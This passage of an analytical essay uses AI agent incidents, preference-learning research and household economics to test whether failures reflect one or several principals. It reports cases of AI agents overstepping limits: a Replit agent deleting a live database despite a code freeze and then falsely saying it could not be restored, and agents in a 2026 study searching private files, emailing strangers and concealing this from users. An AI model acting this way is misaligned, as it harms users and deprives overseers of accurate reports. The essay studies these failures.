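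Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, studied models that combine everyone's preferences into each decision, rather than letting a single ranking decide it. They found that even a researcher who knows exactly how a group combines its members' preferences usually can't test the theory without limiting the number of members. The same is true of several selves in one person. A working-paper version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, shows that, under one further assumption, at most five "reasons" (sets of preferences) are almost always enough for each "mistake". An example of a mistake is choosing Angelo's when three restaurants are open, but the Curry House when only those two are.

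In these models, the way preferences combine can depend on which options are available. Fixed weights don't allow this, because a weighted sum gives each restaurant one total and so produces one ranking. If defenders of the multi-principal account keep the weights fixed, their rivals can use Harsanyi's theorem to describe the result as one person's wishes, but if defenders let the weights change freely and add as many parties as they like, they can explain anything. To make a claim that could turn out false, they have to say in advance how many parties there are and what changes their weights.

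### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software from plain-language descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore an earlier version, but he recovered the data himself.

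Most public information about the incident comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. These include the agent's statement that it had "panicked", which is weak evidence about why it acted, since the agent was also wrong about the recovery.

The instructions seem to have been clear. SFist (2025) quotes one of them, "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The AI Incident Database quotes Lemkin's complaint that the agent changed his code after he had told it 11 times in capital letters not to. He also found that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. A defender of the multi-principal account therefore has to start by asking who would have paid for a lock that stopped the agent from touching live data, rather than who kept the instructions vague.

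Nobody gained from the deletion. Lemkin temporarily lost his data, and Replit offered him a refund. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the incident "unacceptable". He also said the agent lacked access to the proper internal documentation, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. That is a single-principal explanation, in which an agent with better information would have left the database alone.

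The natural reply is that Replit's interest in speed was the hidden party. Replit sells a quick way to build software, and safeguards take time to develop and can make a product more awkward to use. Some evidence supports this. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that development and live apps originally shared one database, which made changes simpler but riskier. Some users had wanted separate databases since at least January 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, Replit introduced them after a public backlash.

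This supports the first step of the recasting, since the missing lock saved somebody trouble. The evidence for the second step is much weaker. Thom's explanation doesn't show that anyone at Replit had proposed separate databases earlier and lost the argument to someone who wanted to move faster. The simpler arrangement also suited many customers, who had come to Replit to build things quickly.

Replit's response counts somewhat against a lasting conflict. Within a week of the deletion it was introducing separate databases, and its current documentation says that the agent can't modify the live one. If Replit had a strong interest in keeping the old arrangement, it gave up that arrangement quickly. A defender of the conflict account can answer that the publicity had made the old arrangement more harmful to Replit. An internal note from before July showing that Replit had postponed the separation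 to release something else sooner would support that answer, but no such note is public.

Even that note would explain only why there was no lock. The agent could have obeyed the freeze without one, and Replit had nothing to gain from an agent that disobeyed.

Treating Lemkin as two principals, a builder who may have wanted speed and an owner who wanted safe data, doesn't help either, because he had already settled that question by declaring the freeze. The reply about speed therefore depends on assuming a lot about Replit: that it noticed the danger, left it for the sake of speed, and knew that customers like Lemkin would have chosen otherwise.

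### Errors that benefited nobody

A second party is even harder to identify in several incidents from 2026. In one, the law professor William Baude was working with his own files when he asked Claude to update the page numbers in his old lecture notes and went to lunch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, which he later restored from Dropbox.

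Claude could have asked Baude before deleting anything, but it might then have been left waiting while he ate, and he presumably wanted the work done by the time he got back. Baude would have both borne the delay and benefited from the safeguard, so the decision involved a tradeoff but no conflict.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a similar accident in a developer's personal project in July. Claude Opus 5 ran a tool that wipes and rebuilds a scratch database. The agent gave it the live database instead, and the tool reset all 22 tables. A few minutes later the agent stopped, said it was to blame and reported the damage. In September another developer wrote that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows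 junctions* explains that the agent had mistaken links to folders for the folders themselves. One correct fact would have prevented each loss: which database was live in the first case, and what a link was in the second.

Accidents of this kind are fairly common. The security company Cyera reviewed 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026, according to *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a report by the Russian news outlet РИАМО. It found 188 cases in which companies' own agents harmed them with no hacker or malicious employee involved. It also recorded real damage in 137 cases, 65 of them from deleted data. Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the company incidents it analysed. Cyera sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such problems, and it did not sort its cases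 by whether anyone's wishes conflicted.

People are still tempted to recast accidents like these as hidden conflicts. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that this wasn't a story about "one bad agent" and blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it makes them safe, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. His account turns the agent's mistake into a conflict between companies in a hurry and the customers who depend on them. Crane may be right about the industry, but in that statement he didn't identify a decision shaped by the companies' interest in moving fast. He had also contacted lawyers, which gave him a reason to look for someone else at fault.

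An experiment can separate the vendor's interest from whatever triggered a particular failure. In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues gave agents simple tasks and simulated harmless errors, such as a missing file or a web page that wouldn't load. Nobody was trying to trick the agents. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (about 65%), the agent did something the researchers' AI grader rated medium or high risk, such as searching private files or emailing strangers. In half of these cases, the agent didn't tell the user what it had done.

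When the file didn't exist, the agent couldn't find it however long it searched, so its persistence didn't help the user. In some other runs, the agent could get around a restriction and complete the task, so the user might have benefited. In one early trial, a web page failed to load and the agent downloaded every text file from a researcher's GitHub account. One of the files contained a safety test with questions about bioweapons. OpenAI blocked the account running the agent, and campus security eventually became involved.

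Jha and colleagues think developers have trained agents to finish tasks but haven't sufficiently limited what they do when something goes wrong. A defender of the multi-principal account could say developers did this because agents that finish tasks sell better. But Jha and colleagues also ran the same tasks without the errors, and the developers' commercial interest was the same in both sets of runs. That interest may help explain why agents respond so badly to errors in general, but it can't explain why they behave differently when a file is missing than when it isn't.

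## Why feedback data cannot tell one uncertain person from several who disagree

The lunch orders could have come from two colleagues with fixed tastes or from one manager whose wishes changed with the menu. The data that companies use to train chatbots are ambiguous in the same way. They consist largely of people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and the usual way of collecting these judgements discards the information that would show whether users want different things.

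### Learning from comparisons

In the standard method, a company shows somebody a question with two possible answers, and the person picks the better one. The people who do this are called annotators. A program then gives every answer a score, choosing the scores that best predict the annotators' choices. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people choose answer $a$ over answer $b$ depends only on the two scores:

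$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{s(a)}}{e^{s(a)} + e^{s(b)}}.$$

Under the formula, an annotator is equally likely to pick either of two answers with equal scores, and has a 73% chance of picking an answer that leads by one point. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores, much as the thumbs-up signal helped push GPT-4o towards flattery. The formula allows for annotators who sometimes pick the answer they like less, but it gives each answer only one score, so it can't represent annotators who value the answers differently.

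*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what happens to the scores when the scoring program's data leave out something that affects people's choices, which the paper calls hidden context. The annotator's identity is usually hidden context, because companies pool the choices anonymously. The instructions the annotator followed and random variation in one person's judgement can also be hidden context.

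They prove that the program then ranks answers by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of choices it wins against the other answers. (The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often.)

Suppose a chatbot could give the person with the café plan an encouraging, a balanced or a blunt answer. Sixty per cent of annotators rank the encouraging answer first, the balanced one second and the blunt one third. The other 40 per cent rank the balanced answer first, the blunt one second and the encouraging one third.

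| Answer | Against encouraging | Against balanced | Against blunt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blunt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The balanced answer gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer the encouraging one to it. The fitted scores predict that only about 42% would. If the company had left out the blunt answer, which nobody likes best, the encouraging answer would have scored highest.

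Now suppose there is only one annotator, who wants encouragement on 60% of days and frankness on the other 40%. Over many days, her choices would fill in the same table, and the program would fit the same scores, because Borda count combines one person's choices on different days in the same way as choices from different people.

Comparisons also don't record how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This spares the majority a minor annoyance but deprives the minority of information they need to afford college. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average value from comparisons alone, however many comparisons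 it has. So these data can't supply the values that the multi-principal account adds up, let alone the weights.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to give each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of their method, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when they used only the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data, and 53% with both. The drop correctly indicated that the data omitted something that had affected the annotators' choices. Here the missing factor was their instructions, and one person who judged helpfulness on Monday and harmlessness on Tuesday could have produced a similar drop.

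### Three explanations for an even split

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that if the choices are anonymous and annotators have to pick a side, no program can tell from the raw choices whether one person was uncertain or several people disagreed.

Their model takes one question with two answers, A and B, and gives each person a lean, which is the probability that they prefer A minus the probability that they prefer B. Someone who always prefers A has a lean of 1, someone who always prefers B has a lean of −1, and someone who is equally likely to prefer either has a lean of 0. Three quantities describe the whole group:

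- $\mu$ is the average lean.
- $\tau$ is the persistent disagreement, meaning the differences between people's judgements that remain when the same people are asked again. It equals the variance of the leans, so it is 0 if everyone leans the same way by the same amount.
- $\alpha$ is the share of responses that express no strict preference, because the person sees a tie, can't compare the answers or would rather not choose. If the form requires a choice, the model assumes that the person tosses a fair coin.

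The share of people who choose A is then $(1+\mu)/2$. Anonymous forced choices therefore reveal $\mu$, but they reveal nothing more about $\tau$ and $\alpha$ than the limits that $\mu$ sets:

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

Every combination within these limits produces the same data. If half the choices are for A and half for B, for example, $\mu$ is 0, and at least three very different situations are possible:

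- Everyone is torn. Each person has a preference when they choose, but it is as likely to be for A as for B ($\tau = 0$, $\alpha = 0$).
- There are two camps. Half the people always prefer A and half always prefer B ($\tau = 1$, $\alpha = 0$).
- Nobody minds. Each person tosses a coin because the form won't let them skip the question ($\tau = 0$, $\alpha = 1$).

The single-principal account fits a group in which everyone is torn, since the group behaves like one uncertain person. The multi-principal account fits a group divided into camps. If nobody minds either way, there is little for either account to explain.

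The company should also respond differently to each case. It could treat the disagreement as noise if everyone is torn, offer each camp its preferred answer if people are divided, or ask a more useful question if nobody minds. It can't find out which to do by collecting more choices of the same kind. Saravanan and colleagues show that when two situations produce the same data, any test based only on such choices must be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

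### Asking the same person twice

An uneven split has the same problem. Suppose 60% of choices favor A and 40% favor B, so $\mu$ is 0.2, and nobody sees a tie.

If everyone is equally unsure, each person chooses A with probability 0.6. Two choices then differ with probability $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$, whether they come from two people or from one person asked twice. If instead 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, two people still differ 48% of the time, but one person asked twice always gives the same answer. The company can tell these cases apart only if it knows which choices came from the same person.

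The general rule follows from how often two choices agree. Two choices by strangers are related only through the average lean, while two choices by one person share that person's own lean, so they agree more often if leans vary. In symbols, the difference between the two rates of disagreement is

$$\frac{1-\mu^2}{2} - \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

With the two camps, $\tau$ is $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$, and half of that is the 48-point gap.

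Asking each person twice doesn't reveal how many have no preference. Suppose 20% of people always choose A and the other 80% don't mind, so they toss a coin. A again gets 60% of the choices, and a person's two answers differ 40% of the time on average. Both figures would be the same if everyone had a preference, with half the people choosing A 80% of the time and the other half choosing it 40% of the time. A "no preference" button would separate these cases, because 80% of people would press it in the first and nobody would in the second.

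| What people are like | Choices for A | Two people differ | One person asked twice differs | Press "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 60% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half 40% | 60% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A, 80% don't mind | 60% | 48% | 40% | 80% |

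An ordinary dataset would contain only the first column of numbers, or the first two if several people had judged each question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeating questions recovers $\tau$, that letting people abstain recovers $\alpha$, and that a company needs both methods to recover everything. The company can still collect most of its data as usual and use the extra questions on a smaller sample.

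The repeat method assumes that a person's second answer depends on their lean and not on their first answer. Someone who remembers choosing A may choose it again to seem consistent, which would make a torn person look firm and the estimate of $\tau$ too large. Waiting longer reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds for good. The fair coin is also an assumption. If people who don't mind tend to favour one answer by an unknown amount, even $\mu$ can't be recovered from forced choices. Showing the answers in random order would help if these people just tend to click on the left.

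Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. They simulated 512 anonymous choices per question, then added between 2 and 64 repeats and the same number of answers with abstention allowed. A program used these data to decide whether to treat the disagreement as noise, personalise the answers or ask more questions. With forced choices alone, it did little better than guessing. It recognised all three cases reliably only when it had both repeats and abstention. Because they built the simulated annotators from the constructions in their proofs, the results are a check on the mathematics and don't show how often real people are torn, divided or indifferent.

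### What repeated judgements show

Annotators change their minds quite often. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared two chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them came back after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 74% of the choices where they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% of those where they had called it slightly better. Coin tosses would match half the time, and a person who chose their usual favourite 80% of the time would match 68% of the time.

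Perfectly firm camps are therefore unrealistic, at least for this kind of question. But the study can't show how much of the disagreement between people is persistent, because participants judged answers to their own questions and no one else judged the same answers. The sample is also tiny.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers out of 100, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items in which one person had scored both. The two scores were at least 15 points apart in 20% of the pairs. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to a chatbot reply that answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, an annotator gave a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100 out of 100,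 and gave an equivalent request in different words a rating of 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM in which the prompt and answer were identical. They judged that 25 of them, including the greeting, gave people nothing to form a stable preference about. These cases resemble the situation in which nobody minds, although the form recorded a precise-looking number. In most of the others, they thought people had reacted to different considerations at different times. When a chatbot answered neutrally about whether Kanye West is a good role model, one annotator scored the same answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.

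In PluriHarms, such inconsistency doesn't seem to average out. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. So even a company that believes its annotators share one view can't assume that averaging their answers will find it.

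### What comparisons between people show

People also often disagree with each other, and the disagreement partly depends on whom a company hires. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which two paid crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts gave different verdicts half the time. On 2,885 comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these, and their verdicts differed on 23.6% when cases where only one group called a tie are included.

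Chance could produce many of the cases where two annotators agree on one answer and two others agree on the opposite one, even though these splits look like evidence of lasting differences between the groups. If all four annotators had the same 82% chance of choosing a particular answer, and there were no ties, two unanimous pairs would choose opposite answers about 9% of the time. Since four different people judged each comparison, MultiPref doesn't show whether any of them would have chosen the same way again.

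Jha found some evidence that the groups differ systematically. Three AI judges each agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. This could mean that crowdworkers look for different things in an answer, or that their verdicts are less noisy. Jha doesn't settle on an explanation.

These differences are easy to miss in summary figures. In MultiPref, the crowdworkers' and experts' choices gave the same ranking of the six chatbots, even though the two groups disagreed on many individual comparisons. Jha estimates that with ten chatbots, there would be an 86% chance that at least one changed places. A program that learns from individual comparisons doesn't benefit in the same way from averaging across them.

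Estimating $\tau$ requires repeated ratings by the same person and comparisons between people, both on the same questions. PRISM has some repeated ratings, but according to Jha, no two people rated the same item, so it has no direct comparisons between people. MultiPref has comparisons between people but no repeated ratings.

Even a very large set of expert judgements can fail to distinguish one person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers to medical questions met particular criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, while about 82% was specific to the case. That 82% could include stable differences of opinion about particular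 cases, momentary lapses, or both. Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate these because no physician judged the same case twice. They argue that lapses could matter a great deal, citing a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### When the question is unclear

Some disagreements arise simply because people are answering different questions. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classified the causes of disagreement in a sample of disputed comparisons from MultiPref and another dataset, HelpSteer2. It found that the request was unclear in 20% of the MultiPref sample and 22% of the HelpSteer2 sample. One user, for instance, asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server without making clear whether they wanted a description or a simulation. Differences over length were more common,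 at 38% and 44%, and annotators also disagreed about formatting and style. A single disagreement could have several causes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than mistakes. They also found that standard scoring programs give one answer about as large a lead over the other when annotators are divided as when they agree. Only the conclusion about taste depends on why people disagree. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers, and because no one judged the same answers twice, they couldn't check whether a person who chose the shorter answer would do so again.

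The physicians' data suggest that missing information matters, but they don't show how much supplying it would help. Physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time when a panel had judged that a medical question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when the panel saw no uncertainty. They disagreed 13.4% of the time when the question was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain. This favours the single-principal account somewhat, because a chatbot could ask for the missing details. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas didn't clarify the questions and ask the physicians again.

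Clarification had very different results in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023). Annotators judged how the meanings of two sentences were related when a sentence could be read in more than one way. Their agreement was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it rose to 0.67 after the researchers rewrote the sentences to remove the ambiguity. On average, 93.7% of the annotators also accepted every genuine interpretation as plausible. Most of the original disagreement therefore came from the ambiguity, and would have been a poor reason to build a different model for each annotator.

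*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller effect for the kinds of questions people ask chatbots. When details were added to vague questions, such as whether a person asking if coffee is good for them has high blood pressure, agreement between human judges rose by only about 3 to 5 percentage points. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different measures and the earlier researchers had chosen sentences for their ambiguity. But the smaller effect suggests that a good deal of disagreement about chatbot answers would remain even if the questions were clearer.

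People can also give different answers without really disagreeing. *ToxiREX* (2026) describes a project in which annotators labelled toxic comments and then reviewed the cases where their labels differed. Their original labels were identical for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the type of label. After they corrected errors and counted answers they considered equally right as agreement, the rate was at least 72% for every type. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because annotators had interpreted the comment differently.

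### Disagreement that survives a second asking

Repeating a question may not reveal whether annotators have different values or just interpret the question differently, because interpretations can also be stable. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three annotators who choose the more "helpful" answer. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. If each uses the same meaning every time, their individual answers will be consistent but they will disagree with each other, just as people with different values would. Saravanan and colleagues make the same point about $\tau$, which measures all stable differences, including differences in how people understand the task.

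So even a large, well-measured $\tau$ would fit both accounts. Suppose that half the annotators always prefer the encouraging answer about the café and half always prefer the blunt one. A defender of the multi-principal account can say that the two groups want different things from a chatbot. A defender of the single-principal account can say that one group imagined a user who had already signed the lease and the other a user who was still deciding, and that they might all have chosen the same answer if they had known which was true.

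Researchers can test this by clarifying the question and asking the same annotators again, at least twice. If the annotators learn that the user is still deciding and all switch to the blunt answer, they disagreed about the situation, and the single-principal account explains the disagreement better. If half of them still choose the encouraging answer each time, uncertainty about that detail doesn't explain their disagreement. A defender of the single-principal account can suggest another missing detail, but has to name it and expect someone to test it.

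The clarification has to describe the user's situation without settling the dispute. If the company tells annotators that "helpful" means "frank", they will probably agree more, but only because the company has chosen frankness for them. Some of the details that Malaviya and colleagues added settled the dispute in this way, such as how long the user wanted the answer to be. A judge who dislikes long answers can agree that a long one suits a user who asked for it. This agreement shows that people can apply the same standard, but they might still disagree about what the chatbot should do for a user who hasn't specified a length.

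## How economists tested whether a household acts as one person

Household spending surveys record what a couple bought but rarely which of them wanted it, a gap they share with anonymous feedback. The same purchases could therefore come from two people with the same tastes or from two people who bargained. Economists have two accounts of how such couples decide, and have found observations that the accounts predict differently.

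In the unitary model, a household has one stable set of preferences and buys whatever it likes best among the things it can afford. In the collective model, which the economist Pierre-André Chiappori developed from 1988, the household contains people with different preferences, and each has a weight. A couple called Nina and Paul would choose the affordable purchases that maximise

$$\mu\, u_N + (1-\mu)\, u_P,$$

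where $u_N$ and $u_P$ are the values Nina and Paul put on the purchases and $\mu$ is Nina's weight. If $\mu$ is 1, Nina decides everything. The model doesn't specify how the couple reach a decision. It assumes only that they never miss a joint improvement.

If $\mu$ never changes, the sum works like one person's wishes, as with Harsanyi's fixed weights, and economists couldn't tell from shopping data that there are two people. The tests therefore need $\mu$ to change, so economists look for distribution factors, which are circumstances that change the weights without changing what anyone wants or what the household can afford. For example, if divorce law becomes more favorable to wives, Nina could live better on her own, which may give her more say at home.

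### What each model predicts

Economists first tested two predictions of the unitary model. The simpler one, income pooling, is that only the couple's total income affects what they buy. If £20 a week moves from Paul's pay to Nina's, their shopping should stay the same.

The other prediction, Slutsky symmetry, concerns price changes. Suppose Nina and Paul buy coffee and tea, among other things. Coffee goes up by 10p a bag, and somebody gives them just enough money to leave them as well off as before. They then buy 4 more boxes of tea a year. If they choose like one person, a 10p rise in the price of a box of tea, with the same kind of compensation, must make them buy 4 more bags of coffee a year.

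To see why, add up the compensation when both prices rise. If coffee goes up first, they need about £10 (10p on 100 bags). When tea follows, they need another £20.40 (10p on 204 boxes), which makes £30.40. If tea goes up first, they need £20, and then 10p for each bag of coffee they now buy. Prices end up the same in either order, so someone with fixed preferences needs the same total. The last step must therefore cost £10.40, which means they are buying 104 bags. (These sums ignore the small drop in purchases of whatever has become dearer, which makes about the same difference in either order.)

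Symmetry can fail in the collective model because a price change may also shift the weights, perhaps by affecting how well each partner could live alone. Suppose that when Nina's weight rises by one point, the couple buy 3 more bags of coffee at £4, 2 fewer boxes of tea at £3 and 3 fewer packets of biscuits at £2. Suppose also that a rise in the price of coffee moves the weight one point towards Nina, and a rise in the price of tea moves it two points towards Paul.

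| Price change | Effect on | With fixed weights | Through the weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee up 10p | Boxes of tea | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| Tea up 10p | Bags of coffee | +4 | −6 | −2 |

The totals differ, so this couple don't shop like one person. But the collective model still restricts what they can do. Every price works through the same weight, so its extra effect must be some multiple of the same list: 3 more coffees, 2 fewer teas and 3 fewer packets of biscuits. If $S$ is the table of all the compensated responses to prices, the model requires

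$$S = \Sigma + u v^{\top},$$

where $\Sigma$ is symmetric, $u$ lists how purchases change when the weight moves by one point, and $v$ lists how far each price moves the weight. Mathematicians call $u v^{\top}$ a rank-one term, because all its columns are multiples of one list.

A test of the unitary model needs at least three goods, because a household that bought only two would satisfy symmetry automatically. *The Economics of the Family* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) explains that a test of the rank-one condition needs at least five, because with four goods every departure from symmetry satisfies the condition.

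### Couples and single people

In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (1998), Browning and Chiappori applied these tests to a series of Canadian spending surveys. The data contradicted symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. They also contradicted income pooling for couples, but didn't contradict any of the collective model's restrictions on couples.

The result for couples would be much weaker without the single people, who served as a control for the method. Symmetry could also fail because an auxiliary assumption is wrong, such as the formula for demand or the way goods are grouped. Browning and Chiappori made most of the same assumptions about single people, so a faulty assumption should have made symmetry fail for them too.

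Kapan found the same pattern in Turkey in 2009, where high inflation had made prices vary much more. But the test did not reject the unitary model for traditional rural households there. That makes the other rejections more credible, since the test evidently doesn't reject the model for every household with more than one adult.

The collective model's success in these tests is weaker evidence for it than the unitary model's failure is against that model. A model can pass a test because the data are too noisy to contradict it, and Browning and colleagues say that economists have hardly tested the collective model against other models with several decision-makers. In one such model, partners buy shared goods without coordinating. This also breaks symmetry, but the extra term can have a rank as high as the number of shared goods. There is also direct evidence that some households miss changes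 that could benefit all their members, and Browning and colleagues find Udry's 1996 study of household production the most convincing.

Economists also use data on single people to infer what each partner in a couple wants. This assumes that people have the same preferences whether or not they live with a partner. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tested whether couples' purchases could come from people with the same mix of preferences as the singles, and rejected the assumption. The Dutch data gave clear evidence against it. In the main results for the other two countries, only two of the ten combinations of periods for Russia and four of the ten for Spain gave a p-value below 0.05. The Spanish samples contained between 4 and 15 single people each.

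Another reason for caution is an earlier Canadian estimate that put the wife's share of the couple's spending at 65%, higher than in any other study. It relied on the assumption that marriage leaves preferences unchanged. When Danish couples recorded whom each purchase was for, the average split was close to half. Single people can still serve as a control for the method, because the control doesn't require them to have the same preferences as married people.

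### The child benefit that moved to mothers

Income pooling is easier to test than symmetry because the test doesn't require price changes. But comparing couples in which the wife earns more with couples in which she earns less can mislead. A wife who loves clothes may work longer hours to pay for them, so higher earnings would go with more spending on clothes even if the couple pooled all their income.

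A Canadian study from 1994 used single people to test whether better-paid jobs simply require better clothes. Among single people in full-time work, earnings had no effect on spending on clothes once the researchers allowed for total spending. Among couples, relative earnings had a small effect. When the wife's share of earnings rose from 25% to 75%, her share of spending rose by 2.3 percentage points.

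A change in British policy provided a better test. Before April 1977, support for children came partly through the tax system and mostly reached the father. The government then replaced it with a child benefit paid directly to the mother, worth about 8% of a man's earnings for a family with two children. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's clothing at about the same time. The couples hadn't chosen the change in policy, so differences in taste between high and low earners couldn't explain the shift in spending. But some families' total income also rose, so the reform wasn't purely a transfer from father to mother.

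In *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, a follow-up with the same main title, Hotchkiss (2005) looked at couples without children, who received no child benefit before or after the reform. They had also started spending relatively more on women's clothing. Fashion or prices may have changed for everyone, in which case the mothers' new income didn't explain the change in spending. Hotchkiss tried several explanations and couldn't rule out either pooling or bargaining.

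Ward-Batts (2008), in *Out of the Wallet and into the Purse*, returned to the question using records for individual households instead of the grouped averages used in earlier studies. Families with children shifted their spending from fathers towards mothers and children, while childless married couples showed no similar shift. Besides changing what they spent on clothes, families spent a larger share of their income on toys and pocket money and a smaller share on cigars and pipe tobacco. Browning and colleagues find this reply convincing and add that the timing in Hotchkiss's analysis was inconsistent.

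People might also spend the money on children because it is called child benefit, whoever receives it. Lone mothers are a good test of this, since they have no other parent in the home to move money to or from. In the doctoral thesis *Essays on intrahousehold allocation*, Ward-Batts (1999) found that lone mothers' spending did not generally shift towards children's goods. So the name of the benefit probably doesn't explain what happened in couples.

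Britain made a similar change in 2003, when it began paying tax credits for children to the main carer instead of adding them to the main earner's wages. The amounts barely changed. Fisher (2014), in *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption*, compared low-income couples with middle-income couples, whom the reform affected less. The low-income couples spent more on toys and musical instruments and less on gambling. They also spent more on their homes and less on holidays, so it is unclear whether the children gained overall. Fisher's results contradict income pooling, but they fit both a model in which partners cooperate and one in which they don't.

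Nearly all the published studies listed by Browning and colleagues contradict pooling, though Browning and colleagues suspect that journals have been reluctant to publish null results. A null result can also be hard to interpret, because giving one partner more money may not give that partner more say. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) reports an American experiment that gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payments only slightly changed who made decisions at home. If a couple's shopping also stayed the same, that would not show that the partners wanted the same things.

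### Why income pooling may be the wrong test

While economists were arguing over the child benefit, some supporters of the collective model questioned what a failure of income pooling proves. In *Collective and unitary models* (2004, published in a journal in 2006), Browning, Chiappori and Lechene argued that income pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a unitary model. They define a household as unitary if its responses to prices satisfy symmetry and the other standard conditions for a single set of preferences. Whether a household meets this definition depends on what changes the weight each member's preferences get in its decisions.

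| What Nina's weight depends on | Does it matter who receives the money? | Does symmetry hold? | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it is fixed) | No | Yes | Unitary |
| Who receives the money | Yes | Yes | Unitary |
| Prices and total spending | No | No | Collective |
| Prices, total spending and who receives the money | Yes | No | Collective |

The second row is surprising because pooling fails, yet the couple still count as unitary. While the government pays Nina, her weight in the couple's decisions doesn't change with prices, so they shop as one person would. If the government pays Paul instead, they shop as a different person would. An economist could call this a shift in power or a change in the household's tastes, since either would lead to the same purchases.

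The third row shows the reverse, a couple who bargain and still pool their income. Browning, Chiappori and Lechene doubt that many such couples exist, since it is hard to imagine a bargain that depends only on prices and total spending.

A defender of the unitary model can again recast the evidence by saying that a circumstance affects tastes rather than power. For characteristics such as age and education, Browning and colleagues think the two readings are often equally defensible. They make an exception for a windfall that goes only to men or only to women, which few people would call a change in taste. The child benefit is therefore better evidence than most.

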